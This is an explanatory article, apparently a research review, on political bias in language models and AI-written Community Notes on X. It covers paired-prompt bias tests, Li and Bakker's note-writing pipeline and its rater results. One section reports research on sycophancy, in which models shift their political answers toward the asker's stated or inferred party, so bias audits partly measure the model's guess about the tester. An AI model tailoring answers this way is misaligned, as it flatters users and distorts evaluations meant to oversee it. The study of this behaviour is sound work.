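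Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might, for example, ask for one essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and another in favour of a Republican one. Other tasks included analysis and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. The small gaps between the top models mean little, partly because the Claude models had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

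By September 2026 the scores for Anthropic's models had risen further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mainly from funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of a position. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of the political requests, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5.

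These scores show that a model helps both sides about equally well when they ask, but it can still lean one way when someone asks it a plain question. This may be why Grok did so well here even though respondents saw the strongest left slant in Grok in Hall's later round of ratings, which followed the study of 10,007 Americans.

When Anthropic checked its grader against others, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic presents this as evidence that models are more consistent than people. Consistency is useful for tracking changes from one model to the next, but it can hide differences in how readers will receive a text, which are what a note writer most needs to know about. If a Democrat and a Republican disagree about whether a text is slanted, a grader that always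 gives the same answer cannot reproduce their disagreement.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, one of the graders, also sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This matters for fact-check notes because a note can fail in the same way, as the hedged one about Governor Hale does.

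Paired prompts would work well for testing notes if each pair consisted of two posts to fact-check. A tester could give a model a post claiming that unemployment has doubled under Hale, then one making the same claim about a Republican governor with identical figures, and compare the two notes. If one note said "has not doubled" and the other said "rose only modestly, despite critics' claims", the difference would be a sign of bias, since the figures were the same.

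### Models that adapt to the person asking

Another difficulty is that a model's answers may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. "Sycophancy" here means adapting an answer to what the user seems to want. For the main set of poll questions, they compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

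With no information about the user, all six models leaned left. Their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the 500 questions that most divided the parties. When the researchers put "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the share fell to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. Measured by the average distance between the models' answers and the public's, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. Some of this difference arises because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left.

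Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models treat an unidentified questioner as someone who expects a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a self-declared progressive. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a test of bias partly measures the model's guess about the tester.

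Another of their results suggests that this guess explains only a small part of the lean. On the 30 most divisive questions, the researchers also had the user claim to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. If the models leaned left mainly because they took the user for an academic, these descriptions should have moved their answers far to the right. Claiming to be a student made almost no difference, and the other two descriptions moved the answers by 0.03 to 0.04 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this probably played some part, but doubt it was the only cause.

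For an AI note writer, the obvious source of such cues is the post, which usually shows its author's name and tone, and often their party. The model must also write a note that this person will not like. A model that adapts to conservatives might soften its correction of a Republican commentator, or it might ignore the commentator and write as if for fact-checkers. The experiment cannot show which would happen, because its cues described the person asking the question and its models chose from fixed options. The paired-post test could be extended to check this by keeping the claim the same and changing only the description of the person who posted it.

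### From 30 words to 280 characters

The critic's main complaint about the Post's prompt was that hardly any real user demands a political answer in 30 words. But AI note writers face a similar limit, because the text of a note on X has to fit into 280 characters, or roughly 45 to 50 words. The Post's short answers may therefore be a better guide to AI-written notes than the long, balanced answers the same models give in conversation.

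An invented example shows how a limit can create a lean. Suppose an ally of the governor posts, "Hale's tax cut paid for itself," and a model drafts this note:

> The state budget office estimates that the cut lowered revenue by $400 million. A state university study estimates that growth recovered about three-quarters of that. Neither found that the cut paid for itself.

The note has 33 words and 210 characters, so it fits on X but exceeds the Post's limit. To get below 30 words, the model could drop the university's estimate of $100 million. Every remaining statement would be accurate and the verdict would be the same, but readers would see a loss of $400 million and wouldn't know that a lower estimate exists. If a model usually dropped the evidence that favours one party, its notes would lean against that party even though each was correct. A limit of 280 characters leaves more room, but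 a note covering three or four serious estimates would exceed that too.

Many notes don't require this choice. The note saying that unemployment under Hale has not doubled takes 104 characters, including its two figures. If unemployment had peaked at 8.3% in between, the model could add that and still use less than half the space. A tight limit may help with a plain factual claim, since it leaves little room for the vague hedging that a neutrality instruction can produce.

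The Post's scoring also cannot be applied to notes unchanged. A correction that defends a Democratic governor with accurate figures would count as containing only left-leaning arguments, and a model could improve its score by adding a doubtful argument for the other side. The percentages in the rerun therefore do not predict how often short notes will be slanted, but they give the operator of a note writer reason to test every instruction in the prompt, including those about format. If the word "essay" pushes a model towards arguing one side, "correct this post" or "explain why this is misleading" might too.

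Neither the Post nor the critic tested fact-check notes, and no one has directly tested how a 280-character limit affects their slant. A direct test would have the same model write about the same posts under several length limits. It would also need a panel of Democrats and Republicans to read the notes, like the one Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used. The Post and the critic relied instead on labels, most of them from models in the critic's case, the two developers used model graders, and Törnberg and Schimmel compared answers with old poll results. A panel could show whether readers notice the slant when a short note leaves something out. They might well miss it, since a reader who has never heard of the university's estimate has no reason to think that the note about the tax cut is incomplete, so someone would also have to compare each note with the full evidence.

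## The instructions given to one AI note writer on X

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the full prompts for an AI note writer they ran on X, which submitted 1,614 notes in three months. They spent a month refining the prompts and the order of the steps. In one prompt, they tell the model to explain "why the post is misleading", a phrase that might push it towards arguing a case. Several other instructions are meant to make the notes fair, but each could go wrong.

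### One post through the pipeline

AI writers could only write notes on posts that enough X users had flagged. Suppose one of these was the commentator's post, "Unemployment has doubled since Hale took office." Li and Bakker's program first collects the post's text, its time of posting, any images and any post that it quotes or replies to, and then goes through four steps.

| Step | What does the work | Result for the Hale post |
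|---|---|---|
| Search for evidence | Grok-4-fast, an xAI model that can search the web and X | A summary of who posted it and how commenters reacted, plus a list of links with a brief description of each |
| Decide whether to write | GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model | "WRITE NOTE" |
| Draft the note | GPT-5-mini, with a new prompt | "Unemployment has not doubled. State labour figures put it at 4.1% in January 2023 and 4.6% in June 2026," with a link |
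| Check the draft | Three automatic tests | The link works, the note is short enough, and its ClaimOpinion score is high enough |

Li and Bakker chose Grok for the search because it could find posts on X and understand videos there. GPT-5-mini then works only from Grok's descriptions of the sources. If Grok misreads the state's table and reports that unemployment fell to 3.6%, GPT-5-mini has no source to check the figure against. The drafting prompt bans claims "not supported by the provided evidence", which may stop GPT-5-mini from adding a flattering but unreliable job-growth figure from its training. The ban can't correct Grok's mistake, though, because the false unemployment figure is in the provided evidence.

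The order of the steps also affects neutrality. GPT-5-mini decides whether the evidence shows the post to be misleading before it receives any instruction about neutral wording. This makes it less likely to write the vague, both-sides note that a general request for neutrality can produce. But the drafting prompt gives the model no way to decline. If the decision to write was wrong, GPT-5-mini will draft a correction of an accurate post, and only the final checks or X's raters can stop the note.

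### Commenters as a guide to satire

Li and Bakker tell Grok to read the top comments and report how people understand the post, for example as "a joke or satire". The decision prompt then rules out a note on a joke or a parody account if commenters recognise it as one and show no strong signs of misunderstanding. This should prevent notes that treat jokes as serious claims. It could also prevent a political bias, since a model that is worse at recognising one side's humour would take more of that side's jokes literally.

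But commenters are not a neutral sample of readers. The top replies to a partisan post may come mainly from the author's followers, who might laugh at a false claim that thousands of other people believe.

Besides using the comments to spot satire, Li and Bakker ask Grok to pass on "potential fact-check directions" from commenters. One of their sample summaries reads, "Many comments say his claim about X is unverified." GPT-5-mini receives this summary when it decides whether to write a note. If Hale's supporters reply to hostile posts more often than the other party's supporters do, the AI writer will get more hints against one side. An organised group could also plant such hints.

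The summary also identifies the post's author, so GPT-5-mini has this information both when it decides and when it drafts. That helps with parody accounts, but it may also reveal the author's party. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment changed their answers considerably when given the user's party.

### When unsure, write nothing

The decision prompt gives GPT-5-mini three options: write a note, no note needed, or not enough evidence. Posts that are mostly opinion or personal experience need no note, so "Hale has wrecked the job market" would probably not get one. For factual claims, the model should write a note only if the evidence "clearly shows" that the main claims are false or misleading, and should abstain if the evidence is "weak, mixed, or insufficient". Li and Bakker tell it twice to "err on the side of NO NOTE NEEDED" when unsure.

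These rules protect post authors from accusations based on thin evidence and keep the writer from treating one party's opinions as errors. When the writer abstained, it more often judged that a post needed no note than that the evidence was too thin.

Abstaining can still favour a party. Suppose one party's false claims are mostly about national statistics and the other's about local events that few outlets cover. The AI note writer would correct the first party more often, even if both made the same number of false claims and it applied the same standard to each.

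### Sources from left, centre and right

Li and Bakker tell Grok to "Cover outlets across the ideological spectrum (left, center, right)" when it searches for sources. They accept sources that repeat the same reasoning, as long as the publishers differ. Covering the spectrum seems meant to prevent a one-sided selection of evidence. It could also help readers accept the note, because the commentator's followers would find it harder to dismiss the 4.6% figure if a conservative newspaper had reported it too.

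This instruction can clash with the rule to abstain. If Grok searches for a right-leaning source and finds a partisan site that repeats the claim that unemployment doubled, GPT-5-mini may classify the evidence as mixed and write nothing. Li and Bakker also ask for evidence that is "relevant, solid, and up to date", which should count against such a site, but they don't say which requirement takes priority.

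*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 41,128 notes that people wrote between October 2022 and June 2023, before X admitted AI writers. The odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.70 times as high if the note had a link. For example, if 40 out of 100 raters would find a note without a link helpful, about 64 would find a note with a link helpful.

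Solovev and Pröllochs then analyzed the 21,307 notes that linked to at least one outlet rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades the political bias of news sources. Notes with a highly biased source were about 7.18% less likely to be found helpful than notes with a low-bias source. This difference is small; if the figure refers to odds, like the model's other estimates, it would lower 64 helpful ratings out of 100 to about 63. The reduction was larger on political posts and for left-leaning sources (3.80% on average, compared with 1.54% for right-leaning ones), although note writers linked to left-leaning sources far more often.

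The study can't show that the links caused these differences. Someone who cites a partisan site may also write a more partisan note. Solovev and Pröllochs controlled for length, complexity and emotional tone, but not for political slant in the wording. They also counted all votes together, so it is unclear whether conservatives were responsible for the larger penalty on left-leaning sources.

Even taken at face value, the finding supports an instruction to cite sources with little bias, which differs from the one Li and Bakker wrote. A note that cites one strongly left-wing site and one strongly right-wing site would still contain two highly biased sources. Among notes with rated sources, links to professional fact-checkers were also associated with 41% higher odds of a helpful vote, and links to public authorities with 20% higher odds. For the Hale post, the state's own table may therefore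 be a better choice than a balanced pair of newspapers.

Li and Bakker counted the websites that their writer and human contributors cited on the same posts:

| Website | Share of the AI writer's notes | Share of human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| CNN | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The AI writer relied more on established news organisations, while people more often linked to other posts on X. Reuters is on Solovev and Pröllochs' list of low-bias sources, and Snopes is a professional fact-checker, so the AI writer's use of these two sources fits their findings.

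The writer's ten most cited sites include Instagram, YouTube, Facebook and Yahoo, but no conservative outlet. Grok may still have followed the instruction, because the ten sites account for less than half of the notes and the instruction applies to the search, not to the links in the final note. The notes averaged 1.51 links, so even a balanced search would usually leave readers with one or two sources. A conservative who sees only a link to CNN can't tell whether Grok also consulted a right-leaning newspaper.

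Li and Bakker also checked whether citing particular websites was associated with higher or lower ratings. Notes that cited Reuters scored 0.038 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for the number of links, and none of the 14 sites they examined was associated with significantly lower ratings. They warn that these results are only descriptive, because writers choose sources to suit the post.

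### What the drafting prompt asks for

The drafting prompt opens with the goal of writing notes that would be "approved helpful by people with different viewpoints". This discourages taunts that please only one side. But GPT-5-mini has to predict what people of each party will accept, and models in the 2025 slant study predicted people's perceptions of bias poorly. It might also produce a weaker statement because fewer people would object to it. For example, "Unemployment has risen, though by less than some say" may annoy the commentator's followers less than "Unemployment has not doubled", but it is less informative. The instruction to explain why the post is misleading works against this weakening, and may be what keeps the verdict in the note.

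Another instruction reads, "At least one URL must be cited." A link lets readers check the note for invented or distorted evidence, but language models sometimes invent links too. Li and Bakker give GPT-5-mini a list of allowed sources, and their program checks that the links in the draft work. A working link to a page that Grok never found could still end up in the note.

Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a stricter solution, used by an AI note writer for American politics. An earlier version of that writer invented links. The program now takes links only from real search results and discards any draft in which the model has typed a web address itself, so preventing invented links no longer depends on the model following its prompt. The program still can't ensure that the linked page supports the note.

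The last of these instructions requires the note to stay "strictly under 280 characters" and the model to "Stay neutral and clear." X enforces the length limit and requires a source link, so an operator could not drop either rule. According to Solovev and Pröllochs, X counts each link as a single character. Li and Bakker's prompt doesn't mention this, so a model that counts the whole address might leave out a fact that would have fit. Even so, the notes it produced averaged 35.8 words, compared with 26.9 for human notes.

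"Stay neutral and clear" is much vaguer than the instructions Stray and colleagues gave for balanced answers. The word "neutral" could lead a model to use a neutral tone, which would suit a fact-check, or to avoid a firm verdict. A note with a neutral tone could still include a judgment, such as that unemployment rose "only slightly".

### The ClaimOpinion check

To keep opinion out of the notes, Li and Bakker used the prompt and also had their program run each draft through ClaimOpinion before submitting it. According to X's technical documentation page *Evaluate Community Notes*, an operator sends X the text of a draft and the ID of the post and gets back a single number.

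According to Miller and colleagues, the ClaimOpinion score comes from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that X trained further to predict the tags and status of past notes. A high score therefore means that a draft resembles notes that raters liked. X has published the training code. Of the 65 accounts that began X's entry test for AI writers, five failed because of their ClaimOpinion scores.

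Suppose GPT-5-mini, contrary to its instructions, drafts, "This is a shameless distortion. Unemployment only edged up, from 4.1% to 4.6%." The link works and the length is fine, but raters tag phrases like "shameless distortion" as argumentative, so ClaimOpinion should give the draft a low score. The vague note describing unemployment as "a complex issue" might also score badly, because it doesn't address the claim that unemployment has doubled.

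ClaimOpinion is much less useful for accuracy, because it doesn't receive Grok's evidence. Its standard for opinion also comes from the raters, so if many of them have tagged accurate corrections of their own party as biased, the model may have learned to score such corrections lower. Because it returns a single number, an operator can't tell whether a draft scored badly for its tone, for missing the point or for resembling notes that were unpopular for some other reason.

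### The missing ablation

Li and Bakker compared their complete AI note writer with human contributors, and its notes received better ratings on average. That result reflects the combined effect of two models, three prompts, a web search and the final checks. Because they never removed a constraint to measure its effect, the comparison can't show whether the instruction "Stay neutral and clear" changed any of the notes.

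Adjusting for visible features of the notes (length, number of links, reading level, emotional tone and toxicity) reduced the AI writer's advantage in ratings only from 0.104 to 0.088 on the scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't isolate the effect of any instruction either, since the model might have written short, polite notes without being told to.

An ablation, which removes one part of a system at a time, could answer the question. A researcher could collect several hundred political posts, with equal numbers from each party, run Grok's search once for each post and save the results. GPT-5-mini would then draft notes from the same evidence, first with the full prompt and then with each of three parts removed in turn: the goal of approval across viewpoints, the instruction "Stay neutral and clear", and the information about the author and commenters. Testing the rule about left, centre and right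 sources would require a second search without it. To test the rule to abstain, the researcher would compare how many notes each party's posts received with and without it.

A panel of Democrats and Republicans would rate every draft for slant and helpfulness, and fact-checkers would compare each one with the full evidence. Testing the ClaimOpinion filter wouldn't require separate drafts, because the researcher could score all of them and calculate the results with and without those the filter would have rejected. ClaimOpinion's own scores should not be used to measure success, because they would favour whichever prompt best imitated past notes.

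Removing one instruction at a time might also make each one seem to have no effect. The goal of approval, the request for neutral wording and ClaimOpinion all discourage partisan language, so if one is removed, the other two could make up for it. The experiment would therefore need a version with none of the three, and versions that add them back one by one.

Li and Bakker's data give a rough idea of the necessary size. In their model, ratings vary between notes with a standard deviation of 0.196 and between raters with one of 0.160, and the unexplained remainder has a standard deviation of 0.304. If each note gets 20 ratings from different people, the variance of its average rating is:

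0.196² + (0.160² + 0.304²) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.044

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two prompts at the usual 5% significance level, the number of notes per prompt is:

15.7 × 0.044 ÷ (difference in average rating)²

Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 280 notes per prompt. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 1,700, more than Li and Bakker's writer submitted in three months. Using the same posts for every prompt would reduce these numbers, because differences between posts would no longer add noise to the comparison. Testing whether an instruction narrows the gap between left- and right-leaning raters would take more ratings, because each side's average uses only some of them.

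Running the test on X would be harder than using a panel. X allows each account only one note per post, so the operator would have to assign posts to prompts at random. A prompt that produced bad notes would also reduce the account's daily limit, and volunteers would spend time rating notes that the researcher expected to be worse. Miller and colleagues plan to create a forum for comparing AI writing techniques directly, which might suit this test.

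## How left-, centre- and right-leaning raters judged that writer's notes

Li and Bakker's AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave the AI and human notes 108,169 ratings. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. The advantage was smallest on the right, and it looks much smaller when the same person judges both notes.

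Both human contributors and the AI writer wrote notes on 814 of the posts, while the other 783 had only a note from the AI writer. Li and Bakker therefore repeated their main comparisons on the 814 shared posts and got similar results. The figures below cover all the posts unless the text specifies the shared ones.

### Ratings from each side

Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups by rater factor (negative on the left, positive on the right). For each note, they calculated the share of each group's ratings that were "helpful", then averaged those shares over all the notes.

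| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The AI writer's advantage over human writers in helpful ratings was about 11 percentage points among left-leaning raters, 13 among centre raters and 6 among right-leaning raters. All three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since the margins of error for AI and human notes do not overlap. But these averages give a note with a single right-leaning rating the same weight as a note with fifty, and they leave out the 314 AI notes that no right-leaning rater judged.

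The gap between left- and right-leaning raters was also larger for the AI notes. Left-leaning raters found these notes helpful more often than right-leaning raters did, by 6.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for human notes. On the shared posts the gaps were 5.0 and 0.6 points, so the AI writer's extra posts explain little of the difference.

Individual human notes may still have been slanted, even though the difference for human notes was small. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, estimated the factors of about two million Community Notes and their authors, and found that 71.2% of the notes fell on their author's side. A batch of human notes therefore mixes left-leaning and right-leaning notes, whose slants partly cancel in the average. The slants of a single AI writer's notes would not cancel if they all leaned slightly the same way.

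Despite the wider gap, the AI notes were better by the standard that Stray and colleagues proposed for neutral answers, because average approval was higher on both sides. The gap would still be a problem for an operator who wants left and right to trust the notes equally.

### Where the advantage runs out

Averages for three groups hide differences within each group, so Li and Bakker also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each rating on X's scale from 0 to 1. It uses the rater's factor, the square of that factor and whether an AI wrote the note. It also includes a separate adjustment for each note and each rater. Without the rater adjustments, the AI writer could look good just because generous people rated its notes.

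With f for the rater factor, the difference that AI authorship makes to the predicted rating is:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The first number is the advantage among raters exactly at the centre, where f is zero. The second tilts the curve, so that the advantage falls from left to right. The third bends the curve down at both ends. For a left-leaning rater with a factor of −0.5, the calculation is:

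0.104 − 0.087 × (−0.5) − 0.190 × (−0.5)² = 0.104 + 0.0435 − 0.0475 = 0.100

For a right-leaning rater with a factor of +0.5, the tilt counts against the AI writer:

0.104 − 0.0435 − 0.0475 = 0.013

| Rater factor | AI advantage on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.50 | 0.10 |
| −0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| +0.25 | 0.07 |
| +0.50 | 0.01 |
| +0.55 | 0.00 |
| +0.75 | −0.07 |

These values are calculated from Li and Bakker's coefficients, not reported by them. The advantage disappears at a factor of about +0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left.

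The crossing point depends on the equation's quadratic form. Because a single curve is fitted to all raters, the many near the middle influence its height at the edges. If Li and Bakker had estimated the advantage separately for raters between +0.5 and +0.6, they might have found zero at another point, or a small advantage throughout. Even if the quadratic form is right, the published standard errors imply a margin of roughly 0.02 either way at +0.5 (ignoring correlations between the three estimates), so the estimated advantage of 0.013 there could easily be zero. The negative value at +0.75 is a weaker basis for any conclusion because it depends even more on the assumed shape.

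Li and Bakker report that AI notes received more positive ratings "across the ideological spectrum". This is true of the averages for their three groups, but not necessarily of people at every point on the spectrum. The 6-point advantage on the right probably came mostly from moderately right-leaning raters, and the fitted curve gives no reason to think that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the AI notes to human ones.

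It is hard to say how many raters lie beyond the crossing point. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) classifies anyone with a factor beyond 0.5 in either direction as ideologically extreme, which suggests that +0.55 is a fringe position. But *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the factors from ratings made in 2022 and 2023 and found that raters in the smaller of the two camps were on average 0.52 from zero at first and 0.41 later. If the scale has stayed roughly the same, raters near the crossing point are ordinary committed partisans.

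Raters in the centre, with whom the AI writer did especially well, are also not necessarily political moderates. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the algorithm's penalty on factors pulls raters with few ratings towards the middle. They found a single peak around zero among all raters, but two camps among those with at least 50 ratings. Li and Bakker's central group therefore probably contains both real moderates and people with too few ratings for the algorithm to place them reliably.

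A single left–right score may also miss disagreement about which institutions to trust, which matters for fact-checks. Andreou and Sirivianos's model predicted unseen ratings better when it gave each rater two factors instead of one. They interpret the second factor, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives with the same factor in Li and Bakker's regression could therefore react very differently to a note that cites Reuters or the BBC, as the AI writer's notes often did. The regression can't show whether the weaker advantage among right-leaning raters reflects the notes' politics or distrust of their sources.

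### What raters praised and criticised

Raters applied the tag "argumentative or biased" about a third less often to AI notes than to human notes (15.4% versus 22.3%), but applied "unbiased language" only slightly more often (48.3% versus 45.5%).

The tags are the field test's most direct evidence about wording, but they are not independent of the ratings. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people called a one-sided answer fair when they agreed with it, and agreement may influence how raters on X tag notes too. The tag totals also combine all raters, so they do not show whether left- and right-leaning raters agreed about which notes were biased.

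Li and Bakker estimated the AI writer's advantage separately for each topic:

| Topic of the post | AI advantage among centrist raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 0.170 | 0.050 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 0.145 | 0.042 |
| Social and cultural issues | 0.138 | 0.023 |
| Economy and finance | 0.135 | 0.041 |
| Politics and elections | 0.113 | 0.019 |
| Sports | 0.094 | 0.038 |
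| Geopolitics and international conflicts | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| Celebrity, entertainment and viral posts | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| Science and technology | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| AI-generated content | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Other | 0.005 | 0.039 |

The estimates for health and conspiracy theories are the highest, and Li and Bakker suggest that the AI writer did well there because authoritative sources are plentiful. They attribute its poor result on AI-generated images and videos to a lack of detection tools. These explanations are plausible, but the ranking is uncertain. The difference between health and politics is about as large as its standard error. On the shared posts, the estimate for health fell to 0.117 with a standard error of 0.071, so it could be zero, while the estimate for politics was more clearly above zero, at 0.095 with a standard error of 0.023.

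The figure for politics and elections matters most for a question about partisanship. The AI writer did well on these posts, which made up between a fifth and a quarter of its sample. But the table's figures describe only raters with a factor of zero. Finding out whether committed conservatives also preferred the AI notes on political posts would require the full curve for that topic, including its tilt and bend.

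The type of post mattered less. The advantage was 0.127 on text-only posts, 0.108 on posts with images and 0.086 on posts with videos.

### Fewer notes shown and many ties

Despite the AI notes' better average ratings, X showed 13.1% of them to the public as helpful, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The average helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.24, and the difference could be due to chance. Both averages were far below the 0.40 that a note needs to be shown as helpful.

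Li and Bakker also compared AI and human notes on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs. Posts with many human notes count more in this figure, because each human note forms another pair with the AI note. When Li and Bakker weighted every post equally, the figure fell to 46.4%, with an error range of 42.8% to 50.1%.

The two figures can differ. Suppose five people write notes on one post and the AI note beats them all, while on each of two other posts, one person writes a note that beats the AI's. The AI writer wins five of seven pairs, or 71%, but the human note is better on two of the three posts. In the field test, too, the AI writer did better on posts that had several human notes. Many of those notes may have been weak, and readers need only one good one.

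Another comparison uses people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these 21,978 comparisons, made by 10,345 raters, the person gave both notes the same rating. Where the ratings differed, the AI note was rated higher 54.4% of the time. This means the AI note was rated higher in about 16% of all comparisons and the human note in about 13%.

Raters who gave both notes the same rating did not necessarily think they were equally good. With only three possible ratings, someone who slightly prefers one note will often mark both as helpful, and someone who thinks the post is true may reject both. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with a large advantage. If wins and losses were similar in size, the average difference would be less than 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, whereas the regression estimate for centrists is 0.104.

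One possible reason is that the regression also includes people who rated only one of the notes. Raters choose what to rate, and a taunting human note may attract more people who want to vote it down than a calm AI note does. The regression adjusts for a rater's general generosity and factor, but not for why they chose to rate a particular note. This problem is smaller when the same person judges both notes.

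### Late notes and missing ratings

Li and Bakker attribute the low share of AI notes shown to lateness, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post. The median number of ratings was 22 for AI notes and 51 for human notes.

Under Laprevotte's approximation of X's penalty for few ratings, an AI note and a human note with the same average leftover rating of 0.5 would get different scores:

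- AI note with 22 ratings: 0.5 × 22 ÷ 30.97 ≈ 0.36
- human note with 51 ratings: 0.5 × 51 ÷ 59.97 ≈ 0.43

X would show the human note and hide the AI note, although raters liked them equally.

About 30% of the AI notes received fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to be shown, compared with 14% of the human notes. Among notes with at least ten ratings, X showed 18.7% of the AI notes and 20.9% of the human ones. If the AI notes had reached ten ratings as often as the human notes did, X would have shown about 16% of them instead of 13.1%, which would have removed about three of the five percentage points between the two groups.

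The rest of the difference disappeared among notes with at least 30 ratings, where the shares were 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human ones. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because notes get more ratings once they are shown to the public. Requiring 30 ratings therefore favours notes that had already succeeded, and it excluded more than half of the AI notes. On the shared posts, with the same minimum, the AI writer's share was slightly lower, at 23.9% against 27.0%, though that difference could also be due to chance.

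Li and Bakker's better test recalculated the helpfulness scores using only common raters, meaning people who rated every note on a given post, so that no note could gain from a larger audience. Across 663 posts, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The common raters resembled the full group in their political leanings and in how generously they rated notes, and the posts had a similar mix of topics.

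That is good evidence of a small advantage, which is consistent with the many ties among people who rated both notes. People who rate every note on a post may be more careful or more committed than other raters, and their factors would not necessarily show this.

In the other check, Li and Bakker kept only human notes written within an hour of the AI note on the same post, which left 190 AI notes and 215 human ones. The two sets of notes had similar numbers of ratings.

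| Notes written within an hour of each other | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 54 | 57 |
| Shown as helpful | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The gap in the share of notes shown almost vanished, as expected if lateness had caused it. But the sample contains only 11.8% of the AI notes, and the margin of error on the gap is about eight percentage points either way. The difference in average scores could be due to chance in this sample, although it was clearer when Li and Bakker used windows of 30 or 90 minutes.

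They also checked whether a note's age affected its ratings. Ratings of human notes fell slightly over time, and ratings of AI notes fell less. After they adjusted for this, the AI advantage among centrists was 0.105, practically the same as before.

X gave the status "rated not helpful" to 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes. This difference barely depended on timing, and the AI writer's rate was lower at every minimum number of ratings. Among notes with plenty of ratings, the shares shown as helpful were about equal. The AI writer therefore seems to have produced fewer bad notes rather than more outstanding ones. This is to be expected, because it abstains when unsure and filters its drafts, while the human writers include some who are careless or partisan.

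That crowd was also a demanding comparison in one respect, because its notes on these posts did better than most people's notes do. The AI writer's 13.1% was higher than the share achieved by 84.7% of human writers across Community Notes, and by 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes. These rankings do not adjust for the choice of posts, and the AI writer worked only on posts that users had already flagged.

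Whether lateness should count against the AI writer depends on what the result is for. A hidden note corrects nothing, so 13.1% is the right figure for the AI writer's effect on X at the time. The common raters are more informative about whether people of different politics accept the text. Miller and colleagues summarise the field test as showing that AI notes beat the human average once exposure is equal, which is fair if "average" is taken literally. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* presents the same notes and ratings at a machine-learning conference, so it does not add independent support.

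### Four differences at once

The prompts, the models, the sources and the label that identifies AI notes to raters may each have affected those notes' ratings, and the field test cannot separate their effects.

Without an ablation, nobody can tell how much the neutrality instruction contributed, or whether another model would have done as well with the same prompt. Visible features of the text explain little of the advantage. Of the features Li and Bakker measured, only the number of links and toxicity were clearly related to ratings.

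Sources are a plausible cause, but the results are puzzling. More links went with better ratings for human notes, but not for AI notes. Similarly, human notes with links to posts on X scored 0.079 higher than those without, while for AI notes the relationship was close to zero. People may be better at finding the one post on X that settles a dispute, such as the original version of an edited video. They may also add such links mainly when the correction is easy.

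In June 2026, Miller and colleagues described a rating form that identifies notes from AI writers in purple text. This label could have raised or lowered the notes' ratings, and experiments on AI labels disagree about their effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites several experiments in which a label made people think less of a text, and others that found no clear effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages labelled as AI-written were about as persuasive as the same messages without a label, even though 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

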